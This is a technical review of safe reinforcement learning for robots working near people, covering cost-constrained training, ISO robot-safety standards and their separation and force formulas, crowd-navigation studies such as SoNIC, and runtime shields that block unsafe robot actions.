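# Safe reinforcement learning for robots that work near people: earlier methods and their limits

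## Reinforcement learning and safety rules for robots near people

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a decision rule by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In robotics, this rule, called the policy, maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Engineers have used RL to teach real robots to walk on four legs and to grasp objects. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note that researchers doing such work value training with little or no human involvement. That is not possible in a human-present task, where a person moves or works within the robot's reach, or the robot touches the person. Examples include sharing an assembly bench with someone and helping someone into a sleeve.

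Engineers and accident insurers write the machinery standards that contain the safety rules for robots near people. They state these rules in terms of distance, time and force. Much of the difficulty in making robots with learned behaviour safe around people comes from combining these rules with RL's objective, which is an expected sum of rewards.

### An arm, a cup and a person at the table

In a simple example, a robot arm bolted to one side of a table has to pick up a cup while a person sorts parts on the other side. Ten times a second, a computer reads the *state*, which consists of the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the cup, and the position of the person's hands as far as a camera can see them. The policy turns the state into an *action*, here a speed for each joint. The engineers write a *reward* function that gives each step a number, such as 1 when the gripper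 closes on the cup and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start of the reach to the grasp or a time limit.

The score for an episode is the *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) sets out the goal in its standard form. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

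where r is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t, E stands for the average over all the ways an episode might go, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a route around the person's forearm that takes 50 steps earns 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61. A route straight through the place where the forearm lies takes 30 steps and earns about 0.74. The reward contains no term for the forearm, so training favours the shorter route whenever the arm can push its way through.

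Training also needs a way to judge an action before the episode ends. A *value function*, Q(s, a), does this by giving the average return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A *critic* is a learned estimate of this function, usually a neural network. Its estimate for the current step should equal the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next step, and training reduces the difference between the two.

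At the start, the critic's estimates are nearly useless because the robot has tried almost nothing. The robot therefore has to *explore*, or take actions with uncertain results, often by adding random noise to the policy's output. Gu and colleagues point out that in model-free RL, which learns from consequences without a model that predicts them, a robot cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. The robot at the table would therefore have to hit the person, or do something similar, before it could learn to avoid it.

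### A limit on the average and a guarantee for each episode

Engineers could simply subtract points for contact. They would then have to name a price for hurting someone, in the same currency as cups. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. A Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up above: states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a second signal, the cost c, and a budget d:

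maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The cost might be 1 at each step when the arm touches the person, or the number of newtons by which the contact force exceeds some limit. The engineers choose d, then use training to search for the best cup-fetching policy that stays within it.

The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the expected cost. Suppose an episode ends at the first contact, with a cost of 1 and no discounting. With d = 0.01, a policy that hits the person in one reach out of a hundred still satisfies the constraint. At 500 reaches per shift, that is an average of five collisions per shift. If the cost is instead the force above the limit, in newtons, a policy that exceeds the limit by 1 newton in every episode has the same expected cost as one that exceeds it by 100 newtons in only one episode out of a hundred, although the two are not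 equally safe. Discounting distorts the cost further by giving later collisions less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200, twenty seconds into the episode, counts 0.13 times as much as one at the start.

If d is zero, a policy that meets the budget incurs no cost in any episode, leaving aside events of probability zero, because costs cannot be negative. But engineers have to estimate the expected cost from a finite number of episodes, and 1,000 episodes without a collision are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true collision rate of about 3 in 1,000. The estimate also covers only the sort of person, simulated or real, who appeared in those episodes. And a policy that meets the budget at the end of training may have exceeded it many times during training.

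Under a per-episode guarantee, the arm will not strike the person in *any* episode in which certain assumptions hold: the hand moves no faster than a stated speed, the camera registers it within a stated delay, and the brakes work. Rare events get the same protection as common ones, as long as they fall within the assumptions. If the hand exceeds the stated speed even slightly, the proof no longer applies.

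Some researchers instead use a chance constraint, which caps the probability of harm in an episode at a small number. If each harmful episode has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, this is equivalent to limiting the expected cost, and it has the same problem that the probability of a rare event is hard to estimate.

### What a person adds

Unlike a cup, a person moves on her own, and her hand has as much to do with a collision as the robot's arm does. Engineers can include her movements in the transition probabilities, but those probabilities depend on things that no camera records, such as whether she is about to reach for a screwdriver or scratch her nose. The policy therefore receives an incomplete state, and two situations that look identical in the sensor data may call for opposite actions.

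A person working beside a robot arm also reacts to it. After a few days with a cautious robot, she may start reaching across its path because it always stops. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* treats this as a basic flaw in the formalism, because the robot and the human adapt to each other, and successful learning therefore changes the transition probabilities that the theory assumes are fixed. For systems that combine methods, the survey concludes that a policy trained on demonstrations and a statistical safety bound calibrated on earlier data become outdated together when the person's behavior changes. No experiment supports this argument, but it is a reason to be careful with any system whose designers assume that its layers of protection fail independently.

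In physical interaction, every training sample involves contact with a person's body, which according to the survey makes sample efficiency an ethical constraint rather than a convenience. A model-free learner has to try a harmful act before it can learn to avoid it, so it needs examples of injury that researchers may not ethically provide. They instead use a scripted avatar, a recording of someone walking, a cardboard box, or a real participant beside a robot too slow or too weak to do damage.

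Gu and colleagues observe that most safe-RL methods leave out human-robot interaction. The exceptions they name use human preferences, feedback or interventions to make learning safer, but most of those still ignore how person and robot influence each other in a shared space. They also cite a study of RL for human-robot collaboration in which Ghadirzadeh and colleagues trained a robot to act ahead of its human partner in a packaging task. That team did not test the policy in the real world or with anyone other than the participants whose data had trained it.

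### How close is the work?

A robot that welds two metres from a walkway needs a different kind of safety from one that washes someone's back. In *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, slides from the German accident insurers, Zimmermann (2024) distinguishes coexistence, where person and robot have separate workspaces, from cooperation, where they share a workspace for a time, and collaboration, where they work permanently as a team.

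For learning methods, it helps to classify tasks by the role of contact. In coexistence, the robot and the person do separate tasks near each other, and any contact is accidental. In collaboration, they share a task, so the robot has to come close, though it can often do its part without touching the person. In a third group, the task itself requires deliberate contact. Fraunhofer IFF's *Biomechanical Thresholds from Other Applications (KAN Study)* likewise separates desired contact from collision, and adds that the load on the body must stay tolerable in both. A "never touch" rule works well enough for coexistence, but it hampers collaboration and rules out tasks that require contact, such as dressing a person.

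*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists four safety modes that industry uses in shared workspaces: a monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. Only the last two leave much for an autonomous policy to do, because the robot does nothing during a monitored stop and a person steers it during hand guiding.

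#### Speed and separation monitoring

Under speed and separation monitoring the robot slows or stops before it can reach a person. Sensors measure the gap between them, and the controller compares it with the protective separation distance, the smallest gap from which the robot can still halt in time. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 on collaborative robots. With its two terms for position uncertainty merged into one Z, it reads

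S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

Sₕ is the distance the person covers before the robot stops. Sᵣ is the distance the robot covers before its brakes engage, and Sₛ is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for a hand reaching ahead of the body that the sensors have detected.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* restates the first three terms as speeds and times. During the reaction time, the human and robot approach each other at their combined speed, vᵣ + vₕ. During braking, they approach at an average speed of vᵣ/2 + vₕ, since an arm that brakes steadily averages half its initial speed.

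Suppose, for illustration, that the arm at the table moves at 1 metre per second and the person at 1.6, a brisk walk, with 0.2 seconds to detect her, 0.4 seconds to brake, and 0.2 metres for C and Z together. The protective distance is then 1.56 metres, of which the person's own movement accounts for 0.96. Halving the arm's speed and braking time still leaves a distance of about a metre. Someone working across a table sits closer than that, so if the controller has to assume that she could lunge at walking speed, the arm will stay stopped while she works there.

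#### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting permits contact and keeps its force, pressure or energy below set limits. *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics* reproduces the collision model of ISO/TS 15066, which treats robot and body part as two masses with a spring between them. The robot counts as half the mass of its moving parts plus its payload. Call that mᵣ and the mass of the body part mₕ. Their reduced mass is

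μ = 1 / (1/mₕ + 1/mᵣ)

The model assumes, conservatively, that the body absorbs all the energy of the impact, ½μv², where v is the relative speed. A spring of stiffness K that reaches a force F stores F²/2K. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F / √(μK)

An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram payload has an effective mass of 12 kilograms. If it hits a body part of 36 kilograms, the reduced mass is 9 kilograms. With an illustrative stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and force limit of 150 newtons, the arm may move at 0.5 metres per second. The permitted speed is lower if the contact point is stiffer and bonier. It is also lower if the contact area is smaller, because a pressure limit applies as well and the same force on a sharp edge produces far more pressure.

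The model describes a bump, after which the arm and body part separate. It does not cover clamping, such as when a hand is trapped between the gripper and a table. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots explains that clamping, or quasi-static contact, can do significant damage, while people tolerate much higher loads in brief, or transient, contact.

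According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, researchers at the University of Mainz measured the onset of pain in 100 subjects to set the limits for 29 areas of the body. Zimmermann says the load limit is based on the 75th percentile of the pain threshold. If the percentile counts upwards in the usual way, three in four subjects would already have felt pain at the limit, so it guards against injury but does not ensure comfort. In *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) asks designers to keep contact to a minimum even when the robot has force limiting.

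### The standards since 2025

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpieces and the task program. Both parts appeared in new editions in 2025.

The foreword to Part 2 (ISO, 2025) lists as a main change the addition of safety requirements for collaborative applications, "formerly, the content of ISO/TS 15066", although according to the introduction only most of the requirements were added. Clause 5.14.5 covers speed and separation monitoring. The calculation of the separation distance is in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims conformity has to follow it. Clause 5.14.6 covers power and force limiting, with contact limits in Annex M and methods for validating them in Annex N. Both annexes are informative, ISO's word for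 guidance, although Part 2 also has a clause on verifying biomechanical limits. Clause 5.10 of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) lists both modes among the capabilities that a robot can bring to a collaborative application.

ISO has moved most of the requirements in its technical specification, ISO (2016), into the main standard, but the specification remains in force. In June 2026, ISO's page listed it as published and marked for revision, with ISO/AWI 15066-1 as its replacement. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, the German standards institute's entry for the replacement project, dates its start to 23 June 2025 and gives its subject as biomechanical thresholds and data for physical contact with robots or moving machine parts.

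Both parts also drop the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, only an application can be collaborative. Nelson Shea gives the example of a weak, force-limited arm, which is no longer harmless once it holds a knife. The definition of an application includes the task program, so a newly trained policy would seem to create a new application to assess, even if the hardware is unchanged. The standard does not discuss this consequence at length.

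*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes another addition to Part 1, which now puts a robot in Class I if its arm weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. All other robots are Class II, and their safety functions have to meet a higher grade of reliability. These grades apply to functions such as stopping and speed monitoring, which have to work each time someone depends on them, whereas a budget for expected cost limits only the average.

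In Europe, CEN's *EN ISO 10218-2* (2025) adopts Part 2 without modification and requires national bodies to withdraw conflicting standards by March 2027. Following the standard is still a voluntary way to meet the EU's machinery directive.

ISO 10218 covers only workplaces where the people present are working adults and the public has restricted access or none. Part 2 excludes healthcare, household products and service robots open to the public, and it does not cover the hazards of a mobile platform's movement. A robot that drives through a crowd or dresses a patient is therefore outside the standard's scope. Its designers can use the physics behind the standard, and ISO says the principles of the 2016 specification may be useful in other areas of robotics, but they cannot claim that their machine complies with ISO 10218.

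### Where safety can enter

For the arm at the table, engineers can intervene at several points. They can change the training objective by adding a penalty for contact or a cost budget. This shapes the policy before the robot works near people, but once the robot is running, nothing stops a bad action from reaching the motors.

Safe reinforcement learning methods can also check the action the robot executes. Gu and colleagues describe three techniques. Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions, replacement substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one, and projection shifts an unsafe action to a nearby safe one. A shield is a runtime check that uses a model to replace or correct any action it cannot verify as safe. Speed and separation monitoring acts at the same point and works the same way whether a programmer or a learning algorithm produced the motion.

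Verification needs a model simple enough to compute with. Where none exists, engineers can train a safety critic, a learned function that estimates the risk or harm of an action. A safety critic can cover situations that nobody knows how to describe with equations, but it learns from examples of failure. For robots that work near people, those examples have to come from stand-ins for people.

The remaining choice is how to model the person, which every method does, even if only implicitly. The model may be a maximum hand speed, a set of recorded walking paths or a simulated partner who reacts. The arm hardly moves if the model assumes that a hand can reach any point within a fifth of a second. If the modelled person always steps aside, the arm learns to rely on that, and it will eventually meet someone who doesn't step aside because they are looking the other way.

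## Collision penalties and cost limits: robots that learn to move through crowds

The oldest way to make a learning robot careful is to subtract points from its reward when it hits someone or comes too close. This penalty requires no model of how people move, and engineers can add it to any RL algorithm. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from small mobile robots that drive through crowds. Several research groups train and test them in versions of the same simulator, which makes their collision rates easier to compare.

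### The price of a collision

Suppose a delivery robot can either take a short path past a group of people or make a detour around them. The detour costs 5 points in lost time, and a collision costs 100. If p is the chance of a collision on the short path, the expected loss there is 100p, so the short path earns more whenever

100p < 5, or p < 0.05

If the short path carries a 4 per cent risk of collision, a robot that maximises expected reward takes it every time and hits someone on one trip in 25. This policy is optimal for the reward values that the engineers chose, so the collisions are not a failure of training.

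Raising the penalty to 1,000 points moves the threshold to 0.5 per cent, and 10,000 points moves it to 0.05 per cent. The threshold never reaches zero, and large penalties create another problem because the robot drives badly early in training. Suppose it hits someone on one in five attempts to cross a room. If reaching the goal earns 50 points and a collision loses 1,000, an attempt scores an average of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −160 points, while standing still scores zero. The robot may therefore learn to stand still before it has had the practice that would make crossing safe. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that a small penalty may fail to produce a careful policy, and that an excessive one may make the agent too conservative to explore.

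Collisions also become rare once the robot drives reasonably well, so a penalty for contact alone gives it little to learn from. Designers often add a smaller penalty whenever the robot comes within a set distance of a person. This gives the robot feedback long before it hits anyone, but the designers have to choose the distance and the size of the second penalty, and the robot loses points for passing someone closely even when it does so safely.

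### Letting training set the price

The usual way to solve a constrained Markov decision process, with its budget d for the expected cost, is to turn the constraint back into a penalty that adjusts itself during training. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy with λ held fixed, which is ordinary RL with the reward r − λc. It then changes the price in proportion to the overspend:

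λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the robot exceeds its budget and falls once the robot is below it.

For the delivery robot, suppose the engineers allow one collision per hundred trips, the short path has a collision risk of 4 per cent, and the detour has none. The detour becomes the better choice once λ passes 125, because 0.04 × 125 = 5. But a robot that always takes the detour has no collisions, so λ falls until the short path is the better choice again. The best policy within the limit takes the short path on one trip in four, which reaches the permitted 1 per cent, because an optimal policy takes all the risk it is allowed whenever risk saves time.

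Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost limit directly at each update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty weight. The algorithm approximates how reward and cost would change for policies close to the current one, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. If the current policy already exceeds the limit, the algorithm may have to give up reward to bring the cost down. The approximations hold only near the current policy, and the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of episodes, so the true cost can still exceed the limit.

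Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared the two approaches in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym. The robots travel to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles, but no people. Algorithms without a constraint earned the most reward but also incurred the most cost. Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms kept the cost close to the limit but earned less reward. CPO, a more elaborate method, often stayed above the limit. The researchers also argued for counting the cost over the whole of training, not only at the end.

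When the cost is an injury, the natural budget is near zero, but Zhang and colleagues report that an agent trained with these methods on such a budget often either stops improving or keeps exceeding it. An episode may have thousands of steps, so a single total cost makes it hard to find the action that caused the harm. The researchers recommend a stricter condition that caps the expected future cost in every state the robot visits. Even then, they say, the loss function in sample-based learning pushes the policy towards meeting the constraint but does not enforce it, and such training rarely produces a policy with zero cost. Their six test tasks include a robot arm that pushes one cube past another, and again none involves a person.

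### Crowds in simulation

Crowd navigation at least has simulated people. In 2017, Yu Fan Chen and colleagues introduced CADRL, short for collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning, which they trained on pairs of simulated agents. The following year a different team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, adopted the same form of reward. It depends on d, the smallest gap in metres between the robot and any person during a step:

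- −0.25 if the robot and a person collide
- −0.1 + d/2 if the gap is under 0.2 metres
- 1 if the robot reaches its goal
- 0 otherwise

Passing someone at 5 centimetres thus costs 0.075 points, and the penalty shrinks to nothing at 20 centimetres.

The penalty for a collision is small compared with the reward for arriving. For a robot with a preferred speed of 1 metre per second, rewards in this set-up lose a tenth of their value every second. Suppose the robot can reach its goal in 9 seconds through a gap between people or in 11 seconds around them. Arriving is then worth about 0.39 (0.9⁹) through the gap and about 0.31 (0.9¹¹) around the people. A collision after 5 seconds subtracts about 0.15 and ends the episode, so the robot also loses the goal reward. If we ignore the closeness penalty, going through the gap has the higher expected reward as long as its collision risk is below about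 14 per cent. A trained policy may be more careful than this calculation suggests, but few people would accept that risk to save a robot two seconds.

CADRL considers one person at a time. To handle a crowd, it works out how good each action would be against each person separately and picks the action with the best worst case. Chen and colleagues instead let a neural network weigh all the people together. For each person i, the network computes a vector hᵢ, which describes the encounter between that person and the robot, and a score αᵢ. It then summarises the crowd as

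c = Σ softmax(αᵢ) hᵢ

where softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. From c and the robot's own state, another network estimates how well the episode will go. The full version also gives the network a small map of the neighbours around each person, because someone who is about to bump into a neighbour may swerve into the robot's path. In one crowded scene, the network gave the largest weight to the person who was likely to come nearest to the robot within the next few steps, although someone else was closer at the time.

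The simulated people started at random points on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and walked to the opposite side, crossing in the middle. They followed ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a rule for choosing a velocity that avoids the other walkers. The robot imitated 3,000 episodes driven by ORCA, then trained by trial and error for another 10,000. Chen and colleagues tested each method on 500 random cases in two settings. In one, the people could not see the robot, so they never avoided it, and in the other they treated it as another walker.

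| Method | Success, people ignore robot | Collisions, people ignore robot | Success, people react | Collisions, people react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% | 57% | 99% | 0% |
| CADRL | 78% | 22% | 94% | 3% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM-RL) | 95% | 3% | 98% | 2% |
| Attention with neighbour maps | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The CADRL row comes from Chen and colleagues' own implementation. Their attention method did best, but its collision rate is rounded to zero, so there could have been up to two collisions in 500 cases. Even if there were none, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and that limit applies only to walkers who follow ORCA across a circle. The team also ran the policy on a Segway robot in real surroundings, but the paper gives no success or collision counts for those runs.

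### When people do not make room

The ORCA row in the table shows how much a method can depend on people's cooperation. ORCA assumes that the other party will also swerve, so the robot makes only part of the swerve needed to avoid a collision. When the simulated people stopped cooperating, its collision rate rose from zero to 57 per cent.

A policy can learn the same assumption without anyone stating it. In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained their navigation method, which has a cost limit, in two versions of a crowded simulator. Policies trained among people who avoided the robot collided in 0.93 per cent of test episodes when the people in the test also avoided it, and in 49.52 per cent when they ignored it. During training, driving towards someone had rarely caused a collision because that person stepped aside, and neither a penalty nor a cost limit can discourage a habit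 that never causes harm in training.

Policies trained with people who ignore the robot collided less often in both tests than policies trained with cooperative people. They collided in 2.93 per cent of episodes when people ignored the robot and in 0.08 per cent when people avoided it. Yao and colleagues point out that real crowds include both kinds of pedestrian, since someone looking at a phone may not notice the robot. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) uses the same kind of unresponsive crowd so that the robot cannot get through by driving aggressively and relying on people to cooperate.

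With this choice, the robot trains only around people who never give way, so it has no chance to learn when a small movement would lead someone to let it through. In a dense enough crowd, it may need that cooperation to move at all.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause named this difficulty the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). When a planner predicts each person's path separately, its predictions become less certain the further ahead they go. As Chen and colleagues explain, in a dense crowd people's possible positions can fill the whole space within a few steps. Every path then looks unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements.

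The simulator that Yao and colleagues use puts 20 people and a robot in a square with 12-metre sides, an area of 144 square metres. A person who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second can be anywhere within 1.5 metres of her present position a second later. Adding a typical body radius of 0.4 metres and the robot's radius of 0.2 metres gives a circle of about 14 square metres around each person that the robot must avoid. The 20 circles have a total area of 277 square metres, nearly twice that of the floor. They overlap, so some gaps remain, but a robot that refuses to enter any of them will make little progress.

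Trautman and Krause argued that people get through dense crowds by making room for one another, so better predictions of individuals would not solve the problem. They proposed predicting the robot and the people jointly, with a term that links their paths, so that a plan can include someone stepping aside. This brings back the assumption that people will make way, which caused the collisions among unresponsive people. Expecting some cooperation can keep a robot from freezing, but if it expects too much, it may hit someone who isn't paying attention.

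A robot that freezes may still be moving. In Yao and colleagues' tests, a robot steered by a *social force* rule, which treats people as if they repelled one another, failed to reach its goal within 50 seconds in 63 per cent of episodes. It averaged almost 35 metres of travel per episode, so it was apparently dodging people for much of the time. It still collided in 21 per cent of episodes.

A more recent approach is for the robot to follow people who are already going its way. In *HiCrowd* (2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues use RL to choose a point to follow within a suitable group of pedestrians, and a conventional short-range planner steers the robot towards it. The people in front open a path, and the robot does not have to assume that anyone will yield to it. The team reports less freezing on one recorded and one synthetic crowd dataset. It also ran the robot, without retraining, among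 members of the public in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) examines a related weakness of learned policies, which may face crowds larger than any in their training.

### SoNIC: a cost limit based on prediction errors

SoNIC is designed to avoid both overconfident predictions and needlessly large safety zones. It predicts where each person will be over the next five steps and puts a circle around each predicted position. As the person walks, it adjusts the circle's radius using a technique called *adaptive conformal inference*. The radius grows when the person turns up outside the circle and shrinks by a smaller amount when they are inside. If the target is to have the person inside 90 per cent of the time and the step size is 0.1 metres, each miss adds 9 centimetres and each hit removes 1 centimetre, so the changes balance when the person is outside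 one time in ten. For each prediction, SoNIC runs three such estimators with different step sizes and favours those that have recently worked best.

In simulation, the circles contained the person's true position an average of 90 to 92 per cent of the time, close to the target. But a person who suddenly turns will leave her circle before it grows enough, and the circles are also too small at first for someone who has just come into view.

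The policy receives the predictions and radii as inputs, and the radii also determine the cost. At each step, the cost is proportional to the robot's deepest intrusion into any circle for the first two predicted steps, or into a 25-centimetre margin around a person's present position. A Lagrangian method keeps the total intrusion at about 16 centimetres per episode on average. The team chose this method because it works with almost any RL algorithm and had beaten some more complex methods in benchmark tests. Collisions are still penalised through the reward, which is −20 points for a collision and +10 for reaching the goal.

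Yao and colleagues trained three policies for each version of the method and tested them on 1,250 episodes. In a second test, one simulated person in five could walk at up to 2 metres per second, compared with a maximum of 1.5 in training.

| Version | Collisions, same crowd as in training | Collisions, some people rushing | Time to goal, same crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL without uncertainty radii | 7.33% | 25.81% | 12.9 s |
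| RL with radii as inputs | 5.92% | 23.04% | 13.4 s |
| The same, with a fixed penalty for intrusion | 5.09% | 19.47% | 13.5 s |
| Radii as inputs, with a limit on the collision rate | 5.71% | 17.31% | 19.9 s |
| SoNIC, with a limit on intrusion | 2.93% | 12.75% | 17.5 s |

SoNIC reached its goal in 96.93 per cent of episodes in the familiar crowd. CrowdNav++, an earlier RL method and the team's main comparison, reached its goal in 86.80 per cent and collided in the rest.

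The version that limits the collision rate is closest to what an engineer might try first. Its limit corresponded to a 3 per cent collision rate, but its policies collided almost twice that often in testing. Yao and colleagues attribute this to sparse feedback, because a collision produces a cost only at the end of an episode and the robot cannot easily tell which earlier decision led to it. Intrusions happen more often and have a clearer cause.

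The comparison with the fixed penalty is less one-sided than it appears in the table. When the team relaxed SoNIC's limit to two and a half times its usual value, the collision rate rose to 5.68 per cent and the time to goal fell to 13.5 seconds, nearly the same as with the fixed penalty. The fixed penalty therefore behaves much like a cost limit that is too loose. The team tested only one size of penalty, and a larger one might have done as well as SoNIC. The clearer advantage of the cost limit is that engineers can state it in centimetres of intrusion and let training set the size of the penalty.

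Much of the improvement also comes from more cautious driving, since SoNIC takes about four seconds longer to reach its goal than the version with the fixed penalty. It still collides once in every 34 crossings, or about once every ten minutes of driving. The simulated crowd is hard to navigate, because nobody avoids the robot and people often change direction without warning. But the budget limits only the average intrusion, and the later conference version, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), claims only "expected safety" for the method.

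#### Faster people, groups and a real terrace

The rushing test changed only the top speed of a fifth of the crowd, and SoNIC's collision rate more than quadrupled. The new top speed, two metres per second, is a slow jog and not unusual in a railway station. The circles grow when people move faster than predicted, but the policy learned to respond to them among slower walkers. The other methods started with higher collision rates and also got much worse, with CrowdNav++ reaching 28.08 per cent.

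Other changes did less harm. When the simulated people followed the social force rule instead of ORCA, SoNIC's collision rate fell to 1.04 per cent. The 2025 paper adds a test with people walking in tight groups, where the rate was 5.71 per cent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge there that their method reduces but does not eliminate the loss of performance in unfamiliar crowds, and that nobody can test every way a crowd might differ from the training data.

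The team also ran the policy, without further training, on a small wheeled robot among real people on an outdoor terrace of more than 15 by 20 metres. In one encounter, the robot detected a person whose path would cross its own, slowed down a second later, turned to pass behind the person and was past after two and a half seconds. It also drove through dense groups and covered distances of more than 20 metres. The papers describe selected runs and do not report how many the team attempted or how many ended in a collision.

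The robot's main sensor was a laser scanner that swept the scene about six times a second. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 25 centimetres between two sweeps, which equals the margin the cost function sets around her current position. The papers name failures to detect people and the scanner's sensitivity to light among the causes of failure. The simulated robot receives people's positions from the simulator, so its 2.93 per cent collision rate does not include collisions caused by such errors.

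### From cost limits to checked plans

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, August 2026), one successor, keeps the adaptive estimates of prediction error but drops RL. A conventional planner proposes a path several steps ahead. It treats the zones around people as soft penalties, so it can still return a path when the zones fill the available space. A separate program then checks that every point on the path is at least the required distance plus the estimated prediction error from every predicted position. If the path fails, the program tries prepared manoeuvres, such as holding still, slowing down, or braking while turning. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and the system records that it had no verified action.

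Guo and colleagues prove a bound on how often the robot comes too close to someone:

share of steps too close ≤ δ + r_T + share of steps with an undetected person or no verified action

Here δ is the target error rate, and r_T is a correction that shrinks slowly as the number of steps T grows, roughly in proportion to 1/log T. If the constant in its formula is 1, the correction is still about 0.17 after 10,000 steps. Like a cost budget, the bound limits a long-run average, and it becomes weak in crowds where the robot often finds no verified action. Unlike a cost budget, the system checks each plan before the robot moves, and the formula counts the moments when no safe choice was available. The team tested the system in simulation and on a four-legged robot, and describes the results as initial evidence that it is practical.

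Other groups are working on the weaknesses of the earlier methods. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) is about changes in how people react to a robot. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines prediction regions with a risk-sensitive objective, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

### Household robots and industrial arms

Researchers have also applied cost limits to much larger models. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces robot movements. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Borong Zhang and colleagues used constrained RL to fine-tune such a model for household tasks, with costs for unsafe events such as dangerous collisions with objects. They report more than 80 per cent less accumulated cost than the best earlier method and a slightly higher success rate. The tasks took place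 in simulated homes with no people in them, so the results do not show how the robot would behave near people.

El-Shamouty and colleagues applied the approach to industrial arms in *Towards Safe Human-Robot Collaboration Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their framework translates a task's requirements and safety rules into the states and rewards of an RL problem, and includes components for explaining and verifying what the robot has learned. In simulation, several types of arm learned to move from one point to another without collisions. The evaluation did not put a person beside a real arm. In later experiments with simulated people, an arm without a shield kept colliding despite a penalty for collisions.

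## A shield that stops a robot arm before it can hit a person

Penalties and cost limits act only through training, so they offer little protection while the policy is still learning. A shield checks each action as the robot runs, so it works the same way throughout training. In principle, this lets an arm learn by trial and error beside a person without ever hitting them. To do this, the shield needs sensors that locate the person and a model of where they could move next.

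### From reactive systems to reinforcement learning

Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, outside RL, for *reactive systems*, which are programs that respond continuously to their surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017, presented at AAAI in 2018), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, applied the idea to learning agents. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, relates shielding to the older theory of supervisory control, in which a high-level controller can disable some actions of a lower-level one. The review also credits Fulton and Platzer with independently developing a similar method that uses a theorem prover to do the checking. Researchers first tried shields for RL in computer games and have only recently moved on to robots and cars.

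A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A *pre-shield* removes unsafe actions from the policy's options, so the learning algorithm must accept a list of forbidden actions. A *post-shield* replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one, which works with almost any algorithm.

Overwriting can distort learning, however. Suppose the policy orders the arm to swing left into a person's elbow, and the shield holds the arm still. The robot then receives the reward for holding still. If the training program records that reward under "swing left", the critic learns a false value for swinging left. The review recommends crediting the reward to the action the shield chose. It adds that overwriting can slow exploration, and that a shield can reduce this effect by picking a safe action close to the original one.

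### A rule that an arm can keep

To give an absolute guarantee, designers treat the robot's surroundings as an opponent in a game. The robot chooses an action, and the opponent responds with the worst move the model allows. A state is *unsafe* if it breaks the safety rule. It is *dangerous* if the opponent can force the robot from there into an unsafe state, whatever the robot does.

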